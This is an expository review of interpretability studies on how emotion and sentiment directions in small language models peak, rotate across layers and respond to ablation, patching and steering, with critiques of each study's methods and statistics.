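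The correlation depends on which peak counts as the main one. Henry found a median correlation of 0.43 using the tallest peak, but 0.05 using the peak with the highest zone score. With the zone-score definition, only 17 of the 29 models had a positive correlation. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so 0.43 corresponds to 15 pairs in the expected order and six reversed, while 0.05 corresponds to 11 in the expected order and ten reversed.

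The zone score combines three factors:

(prominence / mean S) × (1 + C / mean C) × √(width / number of layers)

Prominence is the height of a peak above the higher of the low points on either side. C is the share of the variation at the peak layer that lies along its first principal component. Because of these factors, a lower peak can have a higher zone score than a taller one. In the eight-layer example, the peak at layer 2 has a prominence of 0.3, while the taller peak at layer 6 has a prominence of 0.1 because S is still 0.90 at the final layer. If C is average at both peaks, their zone scores are 0.56 and 0.24. The main peak is therefore at 25% of the depth by zone score and at 75% by height.

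Henry treats the 0.05 as the main result because the zone score is part of the paper's final definition, and concludes that these data do not support the prediction. The first version reported 0.473, with a positive correlation in all 26 models. Henry could not reproduce that figure or fully recover the method behind it.

A larger study by Henry, with 17 concepts and 28 base models, found a median correlation of 0.404 and no negative correlation in any model. Average depths ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration. The result supports a moderate tendency for the tallest peaks to follow the expected order, with about 70% of pairs doing so. It does not resolve the disagreement between the two definitions, because the study ordered the concepts by their tallest peaks, the same rule that gave 0.43 in the smaller study.

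Even if the concepts peak in the same order in every model, the texts could be the cause, since every model processes the same pairs. If the texts for one concept state it openly and those for another only imply it, the first may peak earlier in every model. Happiness could also peak at one depth when the texts contain the word "delighted" and at another when they describe a phone call about a job. To test this, a researcher could write one set of texts that states each concept openly and another that implies it, then check whether the order of the concepts stays the same.

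### The decline in late layers

The score S usually falls before the end of the model. Across 476 combinations of model and concept, Henry found that the final layer retained on average about 85% of the score at the last peak (a decay ratio of 0.848). The decline tended to be larger when more layers followed the peak, but the correlation was only −0.265, so the number of remaining layers accounts for about 7% of the variation. Some decline is inevitable, because the last peak is by definition higher than the layers just after it.

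One explanation for the decline in readability in the final layers is that these layers convert the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. Henry had predicted that a concept's readability would decline more if the words associated with it lie close together in the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for possible tokens. This could not be tested as stated because it assumed a single peak per concept. A later analysis found a correlation of 0.173 between the closeness of the words and the decline after the last peak, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

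S can fall even if the model retains the concept. Two texts that end happily may call for different next words, so their activations may spread apart in the final layers while the distance between the happy and sad averages stays the same. Plotting the numerator and denominator of S separately would show whether the difference is shrinking or the spread is growing. A probe's accuracy is another check, and some of Keeman's best emotion probes were in the final layer.

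### What model size predicts

Larger models usually have more layers, so layer numbers are hard to compare across models. Layer 12 is halfway through a 24-layer model but a quarter of the way through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Relative depth is easier to compare, but model size does not reliably predict the relative depth of the best layer. Across the twelve models, Jeong found a rank correlation of −0.48 between size and the depth of the best layer (p = 0.11). The twelve models are six base–instruct pairs and so are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests.

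Size predicted anisotropy much better, with a correlation of −0.82. The larger models' activations for unrelated sentences were less alike, which may make cosines easier to interpret but does not mean that the emotions are better separated. In Jeong's earlier study, the mean cosine between emotions was lower in SmolLM2 1.7B (0.357) than in Mistral 7B (0.442), and lower in Llama 3.2 3B (0.441) than in Llama 3.1 8B (0.493), although the larger model in each pair ran at 8-bit precision.

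The number of peaks has no clear relation to model size. Across 26 models, Henry found a correlation of 0.11 between size and the share of concepts with more than one peak. The confidence interval extends to about 0.47, so a moderate relation remains possible. Henry also observed that the valleys between peaks were deep in Qwen 2.5 and much shallower in Gemma 2, but did not formally test these differences between model families.

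## How the direction changes from layer to layer

A layer sweep trains a new probe at every layer, so probes at two layers can both score near-perfectly even though the concept lies along a different direction in each. A happiness probe trained at layer 8 may therefore fail at layer 16, even if happiness is easier to detect there.

This can happen because every layer adds to the residual stream. Let d(l) be the difference between the average happy and sad activations at layer l. Then

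d(l+1) = d(l) + the average happy–sad difference in what the next layer adds

The direction changes unless the new difference lies along d(l), in which case only the length changes. Suppose d(8) is (2, 0) and the next eight layers add (0, 4), so d(16) is (2, 4). The cosine between d(8) and d(16) is 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees, even though the original difference of 2 remains in the first coordinate.

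The old probe's accuracy at a later layer also depends on the spread within each class. Suppose both numbers have a spread of 1 at layer 8, and by layer 16 unrelated information has raised the spread of the first number to 4. With the best threshold at each layer, the old probe's accuracy falls from 84% to 60%. A new probe that used only the second number would be 98% accurate at layer 16.

### Cosines and probe transfer

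To follow a direction through a model, a researcher uses the same pairs to compute the difference in means at each layer, scales each result to length 1, and takes the cosine between every two layers. The cosine between distant layers gives the total change, while the cosines between adjacent layers show whether it was gradual. A turn of 73 degrees across six layers could be five steps of about 15 degrees, each with a cosine of about 0.97, or a single step of 73 degrees.

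A probe from one layer can still work at another when the cosine between their directions is low. If the class means are 8 apart and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, a probe whose cosine with the mean difference is 0.285 still separates the means by 2.3, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. The same cosine could give an AUROC near 0.5 if the activations had a lot of unrelated variation along the old direction. The only way to find out is to test the old probe on activations from the new layer.

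Comparisons between models also show that a probe can still work after the direction it detects has rotated moderately. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation of 35 degrees still leaves a cosine of 0.82 between the old and new directions. Two of the four base models had 14 and 32 billion parameters.

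*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests how well probes that predict a model's preferences transfer between layers. The model has about 60 layers, so it is probably larger than the small models discussed here. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were close to perpendicular to probes from layers 29 to 59. The late probes had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and a probe trained at any layer from 26 onward predicted well at the others in that range. Probes transferred between the early and late layers predicted poorly.

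### Rotation in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* reports the largest set of measurements on small models. Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 base models, two of which have more than 10 billion parameters, for a total of 493 concept-model combinations. Henry divided each model into regions around the peaks of the separation score and compared the concept direction at each region's first and last layers.

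The mean cosine was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 small to 0.489 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The largest change between neighbouring layers, measured as one minus the cosine, averaged 0.380, or an angle of about 52 degrees.

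There is limited evidence for Henry's description of the direction as settling at the end of a region. The cosine between the direction at a region's last layer and the direction at the next layer averaged 0.906. But 493 of the 1,091 regions ended at the model's final layer, so the calculation compared that layer's direction with itself and gave exactly 1. The other 598 averaged 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees. Henry did not measure how the direction changes after that next layer and has withdrawn an earlier claim that it stays stable for the rest of the model.

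### How much of the change could be noise

The baseline for the 0.285 is the cosine between directions computed from separate halves of the pairs, which averaged 0.970 at the layer of peak separation in the seven models other than Gemma 2 2B. If the directions at the first and last layers of a region had a cosine that high, the rotation between them would be negligible.

Henry points out that the comparison is uneven, because the concept is clearest at the peak and the estimate at a region's first layer is noisier. The noise-floor formula from the previous section shows how much this could matter. If each half has m independent texts per side and the true separation score is S, the expected split-half cosine is about

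S² / (S² + 2/m)

With 250 pairs, each half has 125 texts per side. The formula gives 0.97 if S is 0.72 but only 0.71 if S is 0.2.

The comparison between layers uses all 250 pairs, which reduces noise. The last column of the table shows the cosine expected if the direction never changed, assuming that S is 0.72 at the region's last layer and that the noise at the two layers is unrelated.

| True separation at the first layer | Split-half cosine there | First-to-last cosine with no rotation |
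|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Noise alone could bring the cosine down to 0.285 only if the separation at a region's first layer were about 0.03. Such a low separation is unlikely in the middle of a model, where the concept is usually still readable between two peaks. It is more plausible at the model's first layer, because Henry recorded the last token of each passage, and one layer of attention may bring little of the concept to that token. Every combination has one region that starts at the model's first layer, and these regions make up at least 45% of the average. Separate figures for regions that start later would show whether the direction rotates as much in them.

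The table is only an illustration, because Henry used the same passages at every layer. If the happy passages happen to mention gardens more often than the sad ones, this affects the direction at both layers and makes the two directions look more alike. Because the noise is correlated between layers, the true no-rotation figures would probably be higher than those in the table. A researcher could avoid the problem by computing the first-layer direction from one half of the pairs and the last-layer direction from the other, then dividing their cosine by the square root of the product of the two layers' split-half cosines. Henry notes that the missing split-half figure for the first layer can be computed from stored data alone.

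The mean cosine of 0.285 also depends on where the regions begin and end. Wider regions have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), since the direction has more layers to turn in. Splitting the same models into narrower regions would therefore give less rotation. Henry first averages the regions within each combination of model and concept, and counting every region equally would raise the mean to 0.342. The largest change between neighbouring layers is almost unrelated to region width (a correlation of −0.07), so it is the safer figure for comparing models.

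Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no rotation. He does this, he says, because the sign of a direction depends on which side the researcher labels positive. But the labels are the same at every layer, and swapping them would reverse both directions and leave their cosine unchanged. The cosine's sign is therefore meaningful. If it were negative, a happiness probe moved from one layer to the other would tend to score sad texts above happy ones. Henry's other paper on allocation zones keeps the sign when it compares neighbouring layers, which is the better choice.

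### Whether to wait until the rotation ends

If the direction is still turning at the layer of peak separation, a direction taken later might be better. Henry tested this with two versions of ablation. One took the direction from the last layer of each region and removed it at the next layer, or at the model's final layer if the region ended there. The other removed the direction at each region's peak. Henry measured how much of the separation between the two sets of texts remained at the model's final layer. Removing the later directions reduced the separation more in 341 of the 493 combinations (69.2%), and a test across the 29 models gave p = 0.0013.

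This result can be explained without rotation, because the later ablation leaves fewer layers in which the model can rebuild the difference. Suppose each of 24 layers adds 1 to the happy–sad difference, always along the same direction. Ablating that direction after layer 12 removes 12, and the later layers add 12 back, leaving half of the full difference of 24. Ablating it after layer 20 leaves only 4, or one sixth.

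The advantage is greatest at the final layer, where Henry measured the result. Removing the exact difference in means there would necessarily make the two averages equal. Henry also ablated different combinations of regions in three models, and the deepest region was the most effective single site in 40 of 42 cases, as this explanation predicts.

To separate the effect of depth from that of settling, Henry compared each later layer with another layer at nearly the same depth, chosen without regard to where the region ended. The later layers did better in only 263 of 493 combinations (53.3%, p = 0.456), which is indistinguishable from chance. Leaving out models with known measurement problems or using a different statistic made little difference, and only one of these eight analyses gave a p-value below 0.05. Henry concludes that the later layers' original advantage comes from depth.

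The control can't rule out a small benefit from settling. No layers follow a model's last region, so in 453 of the 493 combinations Henry had to take at least one comparison layer from inside a region, usually right beside the layer under test. Neighbouring layers often have similar directions, so this comparison could miss a small benefit.

An earlier version of the control was misleading because the two sets of layers it compared were not matched. When Henry reran it, the later layers did better in 361 of 382 combinations. But that version ablated an average of 2.57 later layers and compared them with a single layer. The single layer was at 36% of the model's depth on average, while the deepest of the later layers averaged 96%. Henry has withdrawn the conclusion based on this version.

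Ablation only indirectly tests how well a direction reads a concept. In a comparison of the mean difference with the first principal component, Henry also scored directions from the peak layer and the later layer, each on new texts at its own layer. Between the two layers, the average AUROC differed by 0.0055 for the mean difference and by less than 0.0001 for the first principal component, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This would be expected if rotation matters only when a direction from one layer is used at another, since a probe trained and tested at the same layer is unaffected by how the direction changes in later layers.

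### One feature or several

A change in direction between layers has two possible explanations. The model may represent a single feature, such as happiness, along a different direction in each layer. It may instead compute several features that all differ between the happy and sad texts, such as positive words in the early layers and a good outcome in the later ones. The researcher cannot separate these features using the pairs, so they all get the same label.

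Henry compared the directions at shallow and deep peaks in 34 combinations of model and concept with more than one peak. The average cosines for the six concepts ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Some averages come from very few models (only four for credibility). Sentiment is not among the six concepts because it never had two peaks in this dataset, so the result provides no direct evidence about happiness.

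Cosines in this range fit both explanations. In the example at the start of this section, d(8) is (2, 0) and d(16) is (2, 4). The second number could represent a separate feature that the model computes from the whole sentence, or it could represent the same feature as the first number in another way.

Henry found blocks of layers with similar directions, and in some models the cosine between neighbouring layers fell to 0.35 at the boundary between two blocks. The first version of the paper called this a phase transition, but Henry withdrew that description after a further check showed that the direction did not reliably change at those boundaries. Even a sharp boundary would not have shown that the two blocks use separate features, since a single layer could also move one feature to a new direction.

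Henry also tested whether shallow peaks reflect individual words by comparing the directions at those peaks with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The cosine similarities were about 0.02 for both shallow and deep peaks. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because attention multiplies a word's vector by learned weights when it copies information about the word to the last token, so the result need not point along the word's embedding.

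*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) supports the idea that features rotate. It approximates what a layer adds to an activation h as Ah, for some matrix A, so the activation becomes (I + A)h. Any such matrix combines a rotation with a stretch, and the paper reports that the rotation turns the concept directions together, as a rigid frame. Under a purely rigid rotation, "happy" and "grateful" would both change direction while the cosine between them stayed the same. But the paper describes the rotation as small, so it is unclear whether rotation could produce changes as large as Henry's.

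The stable arrangement of emotions that van der Ben and colleagues found in Gemma is consistent with this, but their similarity measure is unaffected by rotation, so it can't show whether the directions rotated.

Testing the probes on new texts would show whether they detect the same feature better than computing more cosines would. A researcher could train one probe at the shallow peak and another at the deep peak, then apply each at its own layer to texts on which the suspected features disagree. For example, a feature based on single words and one based on the whole phrase should differ on "I was hardly happy about it", whereas both may be positive for "I couldn't be happier". The probes would be detecting different properties if they consistently disagreed on such texts, while agreement on many kinds of difficult text would make a single feature with a changing direction more plausible.

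### Choosing a layer

The layer with the best held-out score can still be used to read a concept even if the direction rotates there. If several layers score about the same, a good choice is one with a high split-half cosine and a direction similar to those of the neighbouring layers. The similarity reduces the harm from an indexing error of one layer. Where the direction turns by 52 degrees from one layer to the next, that error would give a direction whose cosine with the intended one is only 0.62.

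The exact layer may matter little. In a test on eight models, Henry split the pairs in half and used each half to select the layer after a region. The two selections matched in only 55.2% of cases. Yet when one half was used to select the layer and the other to compute the directions, the selected layer still beat the peak in 112 of 134 cases, compared with 113 before. Reporting a range of layers with similar results is therefore more informative than reporting a single best layer.

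Directions for different concepts should be compared at the same layer. Otherwise, a low cosine between "happy" at layer 12 and "grateful" at layer 16 could reflect the difference in layer rather than a difference between the concepts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, avoided this in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by computing the cosines within each layer and then averaging them over the layers.

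A researcher who intervenes at several layers should likewise estimate a direction at each one. Henry mentions a pilot on sentiment in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, in which a single fixed direction had almost no steering effect in the deep layers, while a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect. The pilot covered one model and one concept, and nobody had independently checked whether the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

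If a probe has to work at another layer, the researcher should measure its AUROC there on held-out texts and then reset its threshold, because the average activation usually changes between layers.

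## Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can detect a concept accurately at every layer even if the concept has no effect on the model's output. The next word may not depend on the concept. For example, if a happy letter stops partway through a postcode, the rest of the postcode doesn't depend on the letter's mood. The direction u may also have no effect on later layers. Ignoring rescaling, attention and the MLP each start by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix W. Adding a·u to the activation changes the result by a·Wu, so if Wu is zero for every later component, the direction cannot affect the output. Or the direction may track something that is only correlated with what the model uses, such as happiness when the answer depends on success.

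### What each intervention can prove

Suppose an activation has four numbers, and the model answers "positive" if the last three add up to more than zero. A happy text has the activation (1, 1, 1, 0), a sad one (−1, −1, −1, 0) and a neutral one (0, 0, 0, 0). Without intervention, the sum is 2 for the happy text and 0 for the neutral one. The table gives the sum after each intervention.

| Direction | Happy text, ablated | Happy text, patched from the sad one | Neutral text, steered by 1 |
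|---|---|---|---|
| First number: readable but unused | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second number: one of two copies | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second and third numbers together | 0 | −2 | 1.41 |
| Fourth number: zero in every real text | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A probe could read mood perfectly from the first number, but changing that number does not change the model's answer. Ablating the second number leaves the answer positive because the third holds a copy, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignores a direction. Steering along the fourth number changes the answer, even though that number has no effect when the model processes real texts.

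Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction for its answer, steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to change the answer, and patching tests whether the answer follows when the value along the direction is replaced with the value from another text. Patching is usually the most direct test of use, because both the original and replacement values come from real texts.

Ablation can also do damage unrelated to the concept. If the component is about 22 in happy texts and 18 in sad ones, setting it to zero gives a value that no text has. Replacing it with the average, 20, removes the difference and stays within the normal range.

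### Patching a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues patched sentiment directions in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, one layer at a time. They computed every direction from their film-review templates, then tested it on templates with new adjectives and on real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives each method's results at its best layer. The shift is the average change in the logit difference between a positive and a negative answer. A shift of 100% appears to mean a complete swap with the partner text, since a shift of 73.9% flipped most answers.

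| Method | Templates: shift | Templates: answers flipped | Real reviews: shift | Real reviews: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Two-cluster k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
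| Random direction | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

This is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions to complete the templates. On real reviews, the mean difference keeps only 37% of its effect. The other methods keep between 28% and 43%, so the loss comes mainly from the change of texts rather than from any one method. In the templates, an adjective and a verb carry all the sentiment. A real review can express it through a comparison or a remark about the plot, and the model may represent that partly along other directions.

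The pairing of the reviews may explain some of the loss. Phrases of equal length can have their sentiment words in different positions, so a patch can put the value from "dull" onto "the". This cannot explain why distributed alignment search, which trains the direction on the model's output, did so much better on the same pairs. The templates contained enough information to find a more effective direction than the mean difference.

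Training on the output risked overfitting. When the search could use two or three dimensions instead of one, the shift on templates stayed near 110%, but on real reviews it fell to 42.8% and 35.9%, respectively. Two further measurements would help explain the gap between templates and real reviews. Patching the entire activation in the real reviews would show the largest shift possible with those pairs, and a mean difference computed from separate real reviews would show how much of the shift is lost by using templates to find the direction.

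Tigges and colleagues made the first of these comparisons for the templates in GPT-2 small. They patched the attention heads that process sentiment, at the adjective and the verb. Patching along all directions shifted the logit difference by 75% and flipped 97% of the answers. Patching only along the sentiment direction shifted the logit difference by 54.8%, nearly three quarters as much, and flipped 58.3% of the answers.

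### Patching whole activations

Other experiments replace the entire activation, which tests whether the activation at a given layer and token holds relevant information, but not whether a particular direction does. *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, an informal blog-post experiment, did this for good news in the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Its methods and prompts closely resemble those in Venkatesh's study of good and bad news, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

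The experimenter copied activations from 50 good-news prompts and 50 bad-news prompts into neutral versions, one layer at a time, and compared the scores of words such as "congratulations" with those of words such as "noted". In 70% of cases in Llama and 84% in Qwen, good news raised the score and bad news about the same situation lowered it.

A keyword detector would also flip consistently, because the copied activations can carry the difference between "accepted" and "rejected". The blog post is therefore wrong to present the consistent flips as evidence against keyword detection. The result shows that activations from happy text can make the reply warmer. To find out whether a happiness direction is responsible, the experimenter would have to patch only the component along that direction and compare the effect with that of the full patch.

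Keeman copied whole activations from one emotional text to another at the colon after "Answer", just before the model names an emotion. At the best layers in three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, this shifted the answer toward the source text's emotion in 75 to 87.5% of cases for texts with emotion words, and in 45 to 62.5% for vignettes without them. Random guessing among eight emotions would give 12.5%. But at a late layer, the final token's activation may already encode the answer, so the patch could just copy the word the model was about to write. This may have happened in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, where the best layer for texts with emotion words was 38 of 42.

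Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into the vignettes. The patch succeeded in about seven of eight pairs when both texts conveyed the same emotion and in all 17 when the emotions differed. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then works out the vignette's own emotion. However, the paper defines success as a shift toward the source text's emotion. A successful patch from a rage text into a grief vignette therefore moved the answer toward rage, so it transferred the specific emotion. The result would support Keeman's conclusion only if success meant naming the vignette's emotion correctly, and even then Keeman would need to compare the patched answers with unpatched ones.

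Keeman also removed the output of one layer's attention or MLP at a time. In the 1-billion-parameter instruct model, removing any one of 12 of the 16 attention layers lowered accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20%, while only one attention layer had that effect on the texts with emotion words. In the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, at most one attention layer had that effect on either set of texts. This suggests that the small model needs more of its layers to identify an emotion from a situation. These results provide little evidence about any emotion direction, because removing a layer also disrupts its other work, such as processing the question.

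### Ablation and the random baseline

Ablating the sentiment direction lowered Pythia's accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, which is direct evidence that the model needed that direction for the task. Henry ran far more ablations but measured the separation of the texts at the final layer, not the model's output. Ablating concept directions reduced that separation by 66.3% on average, and ablating random ones reduced it by 0.07%.

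These averages cover 472 of the 493 combinations of model and concept. Henry left out the other 21 because removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation. Most of those 21 came from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, where ablation often pushed the two sets further apart. In all 472, removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions. This is partly a result of the selection, since a direction whose removal doesn't reduce the separation would rarely beat all ten.

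A smaller separation may not change the output, because the final activation still passes through the unembedding, which may give little weight to the difference that the ablation removed. A probe can also still read the concept after the ablation. The separation fell by 38.6% on average in the Gemma models, but Henry reports that in Gemma 2 2B the ablation removed almost no information that a probe could use. Henry has designed a version of the experiment that measures the model's output but has not run it.

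The random directions are also a weak control. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages 1/d, which is about 0.1% when d is 1,024. Removing a random direction therefore leaves almost all of the happy–sad difference in place, along with almost everything else in the activation. An activation of length 100 typically has a component of about 3 along a random direction, but might have one of 20 along a concept direction.

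The typical ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but Henry does not treat it as a measure of effect size because it roughly doubles when a model's width doubles. The comparison shows only that removing an arbitrary direction does not destroy the separation. Tigges and colleagues' random patches have the same weakness, because swapping the value along a random direction hardly changes the activation.

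A stricter control would ablate a different direction that removes about as much of the activation as the concept direction. For happiness, the researcher could use the main axis of variation in the activations for the same texts, a direction computed after shuffling the labels within pairs, or the direction for an unrelated concept such as formality. If ablating formality lowered accuracy on sentiment as much as ablating happiness did, the drop would not be specific to happiness.

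Ablating a concept at more layers does not always remove more of it. When Henry ablated all of a concept's regions at once in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, the final separation never fell further than when he ablated only the most effective region. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating all the regions lowered the separation further in 13 of 16 cases. One possible reason is that an early ablation changes the later activations, so a direction measured in the unaltered model no longer matches the concept's direction in them. Recomputing each later direction after the earlier ablations would test this.

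### Steering small models with emotion vectors

Jeong steered nine models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The scenarios included making an aggressive text calm, a sad one happy and a neutral one hostile. At every layer, Jeong added the emotion's unit vector multiplied by the length of the activation and by a chosen strength. A strength of 0.02 therefore adds a vector 2% as long as the activation.

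A separate emotion classifier, which had no access to the activations, detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, about 20 would be expected, but the cases are not fully independent because they include related models and both base and instruct versions. The classifier is also less reliable for subtler emotions. Its label matched the intended one for 14 of Jeong's 15 passages about basic emotions, such as happiness and anger, but for only 13 of 45 passages about subtler ones.

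Jeong also varied the strength while steering GPT-2 from aggressive to calm. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. This sudden change could reflect a threshold in the model's emotions, or it could come from how Jeong generated the text. The model always wrote the most likely next token, so a small change in the scores doesn't affect the text until it puts a different token first, and then everything after that token can change too. The sweep used only five strengths.

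The calm vector increased joy, so it may have made the text more pleasant in general rather than specifically calmer. One could test this by steering with vectors for several pleasant emotions and checking whether readers can tell the results apart. Jeong did not compare the emotion vectors with random vectors of the same length. This comparison would show how much of the deterioration at high strengths is due to the size of the change to the activation. Random vectors are a better control for steering than for ablation because, in steering, they change the activation by the same amount as the emotion vectors.

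That deterioration was severe in some models. Jeong measured it by perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds the text more predictable.

| Model | Perplexity at strength 0.005 | Perplexity at strength 0.05 | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | coherent |
| Gemma 2 2B base | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B instruct | 40.8 | 958.8 | incoherent |
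| Llama 3.2 3B base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | incoherent |

Endless repetition is easy to predict, so low perplexity does not show that text is good. Gemma-3 produced strings such as "contentment contentment". Perplexity fell proportionally even more for the base version of Gemma 2, so its classification as coherent is doubtful without the texts themselves.

A given strength also produces a larger total change in a deeper model. If the activations kept the same length and the additions accumulated, a strength of 0.05 would add up to 60% of that length over GPT-2's 12 layers and 140% over the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. Depth cannot be the only cause, because Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and did not become incoherent in the same way.

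At high steering strengths, Qwen began to insert Chinese words. Steering toward "desperate" produced a word for searching, and steering toward "hostile" produced one for invading. Jeong suggests that the vectors encode the experience of an emotion, not just its name. The words fit the emotions, but they come from a few examples in one model family, at strengths where the text was starting to break down.

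### Why raw projection changes are not comparable

Jeong also reports how much steering changed the component along each emotion vector. For "happy", the change was 16 in the base version of Llama 3.2, 61 in GPT-2 and 7,591 in the base version of Gemma-3. These values can't be compared across models as a measure of how much happier the output became.

Adding a·u raises h·u by exactly a, whatever the vector represents. Jeong made a proportional to the activation's length, so models with longer activations get larger changes. At a strength of 0.02, h·u rises by 1 in a layer where activations have length 50, and by 100 where they have length 5,000. Attention and the MLP rescale the activation before using it, so both changes are the same size relative to what the later layers receive.

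Jeong attributes most of the variation to anisotropy, but differences in activation length would be enough to explain it on their own. The two explanations overlap because a few very large values make activations both longer and more alike. Llama had the smallest changes in projection and the largest rise in perplexity, so the raw change in projection is a poor guide to how strongly the intervention affected a model.

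Dividing each change in the projection by the distance between the average happy and sad activations along u would make the changes easier to compare. A change of 8 is twice that distance if the averages are 4 apart, but only a tenth of it if they are 80 apart. Even then, a change in the projection shows only that the researcher added the vector, so the evidence that steering worked has to come from the text the model generates.

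### Which pairs give reliable steering

Steering can improve the average result while having the opposite effect on some prompts. In the Llama 2 chat model, Braun computed each of 36 steering directions from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. Behaviours whose pair differences pointed in more similar directions tended to show a larger average effect and fewer answers moving the wrong way.

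The agreement between pairs is closely related to the number of pairs a stable direction needs. If every pair difference is the mean difference plus an unrelated quirk, its cosine with the mean difference is about

c = 1/√(1 + q)

where q is, as before, the squared length of the quirks relative to the mean difference. With the values of q that Henry estimated, c would be about 0.48 in GPT-2 and 0.14 for the typical concept in Gemma 2 2B. The formula also explains why Braun's steerable behaviours needed fewer pairs. For most of the 36, a direction from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the one from all 500 available pairs, and the most steerable behaviours reached that level sooner. (The smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosines somewhat.)

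How well the two sides separate along the steering direction also predicted success. Braun measured this with

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

where the means and variances are those of the texts' components along the direction. Unlike the separation score S, d′ ignores variation in every other direction. In the earlier example of an early layer where S was only 0.13, d′ is 4.

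Both predictors suggest that steering works better when a single direction describes the behaviour well. This is a correlation across behaviours in one model, so it does not establish that making the pairs more alike would improve steering. Low agreement among the pairs is still a useful warning that steering may work poorly. But pairs can also agree because they share a confound, such as an exclamation mark, so high agreement does not show that the direction represents the right concept.

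### Features behind the probe and behind the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked whether the computations that raise a probe's score are the same ones that determine the next token. They approximated the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with a transcoder, a network that replaces an MLP's output with a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe score and which to the next token's logit, then removed different groups of features. The table gives the results for sentiment at layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, where the probe direction was the mean difference between positive and negative film reviews.

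| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe score afterward | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.3 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the probe | 203 | −12.1 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the output | 394 | 28.7 | 100% |
| Those that contribute to both | 174 | 0.6 | 30% |

Removing the features that feed only the probe turned its score negative but did not change the next token in any prompt. Removing those that feed only the output had the opposite result. A probe's score and a model's answer can therefore depend on largely different features.

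Palit and colleagues conclude more broadly that representing a concept and producing an output are separable mechanisms. Their grouping of the features favours this conclusion, because they counted a feature as probe-only when the tracing found no important contribution to the output. The shared features fit the conclusion less well, since removing them nearly eliminated the sentiment score and also changed the next token in 30% of prompts. For truthfulness, removing the shared features changed the next token in 67% of prompts, and removing even the probe-only features changed it in 25%. The test also does not detect changes in probability that leave the same token most likely.

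The separation was weaker evidence in Llama-3.2-1B. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and removing the features behind it hardly changed the probe's score, so the model had little representation of the concept to separate from its output.

Some features behind the sentiment probe did not represent sentiment. The most informative one was active in 87 of 100 prompts, about equally for positive and negative reviews, and seems to detect the kind of text. Another responded to positive superlatives, even in proper names.

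The main limitation is that the chosen output is the next token after a film review, which may be a comma or the start of another sentence. Neither requires the model to use the review's sentiment. Tigges and colleagues ended their prompts with "Review Sentiment:", so the model had to use sentiment to answer correctly, and ablating the direction lowered accuracy on those prompts. Tracing the features on prompts with that ending would show whether the two circuits stay separate when the next token depends on the concept.
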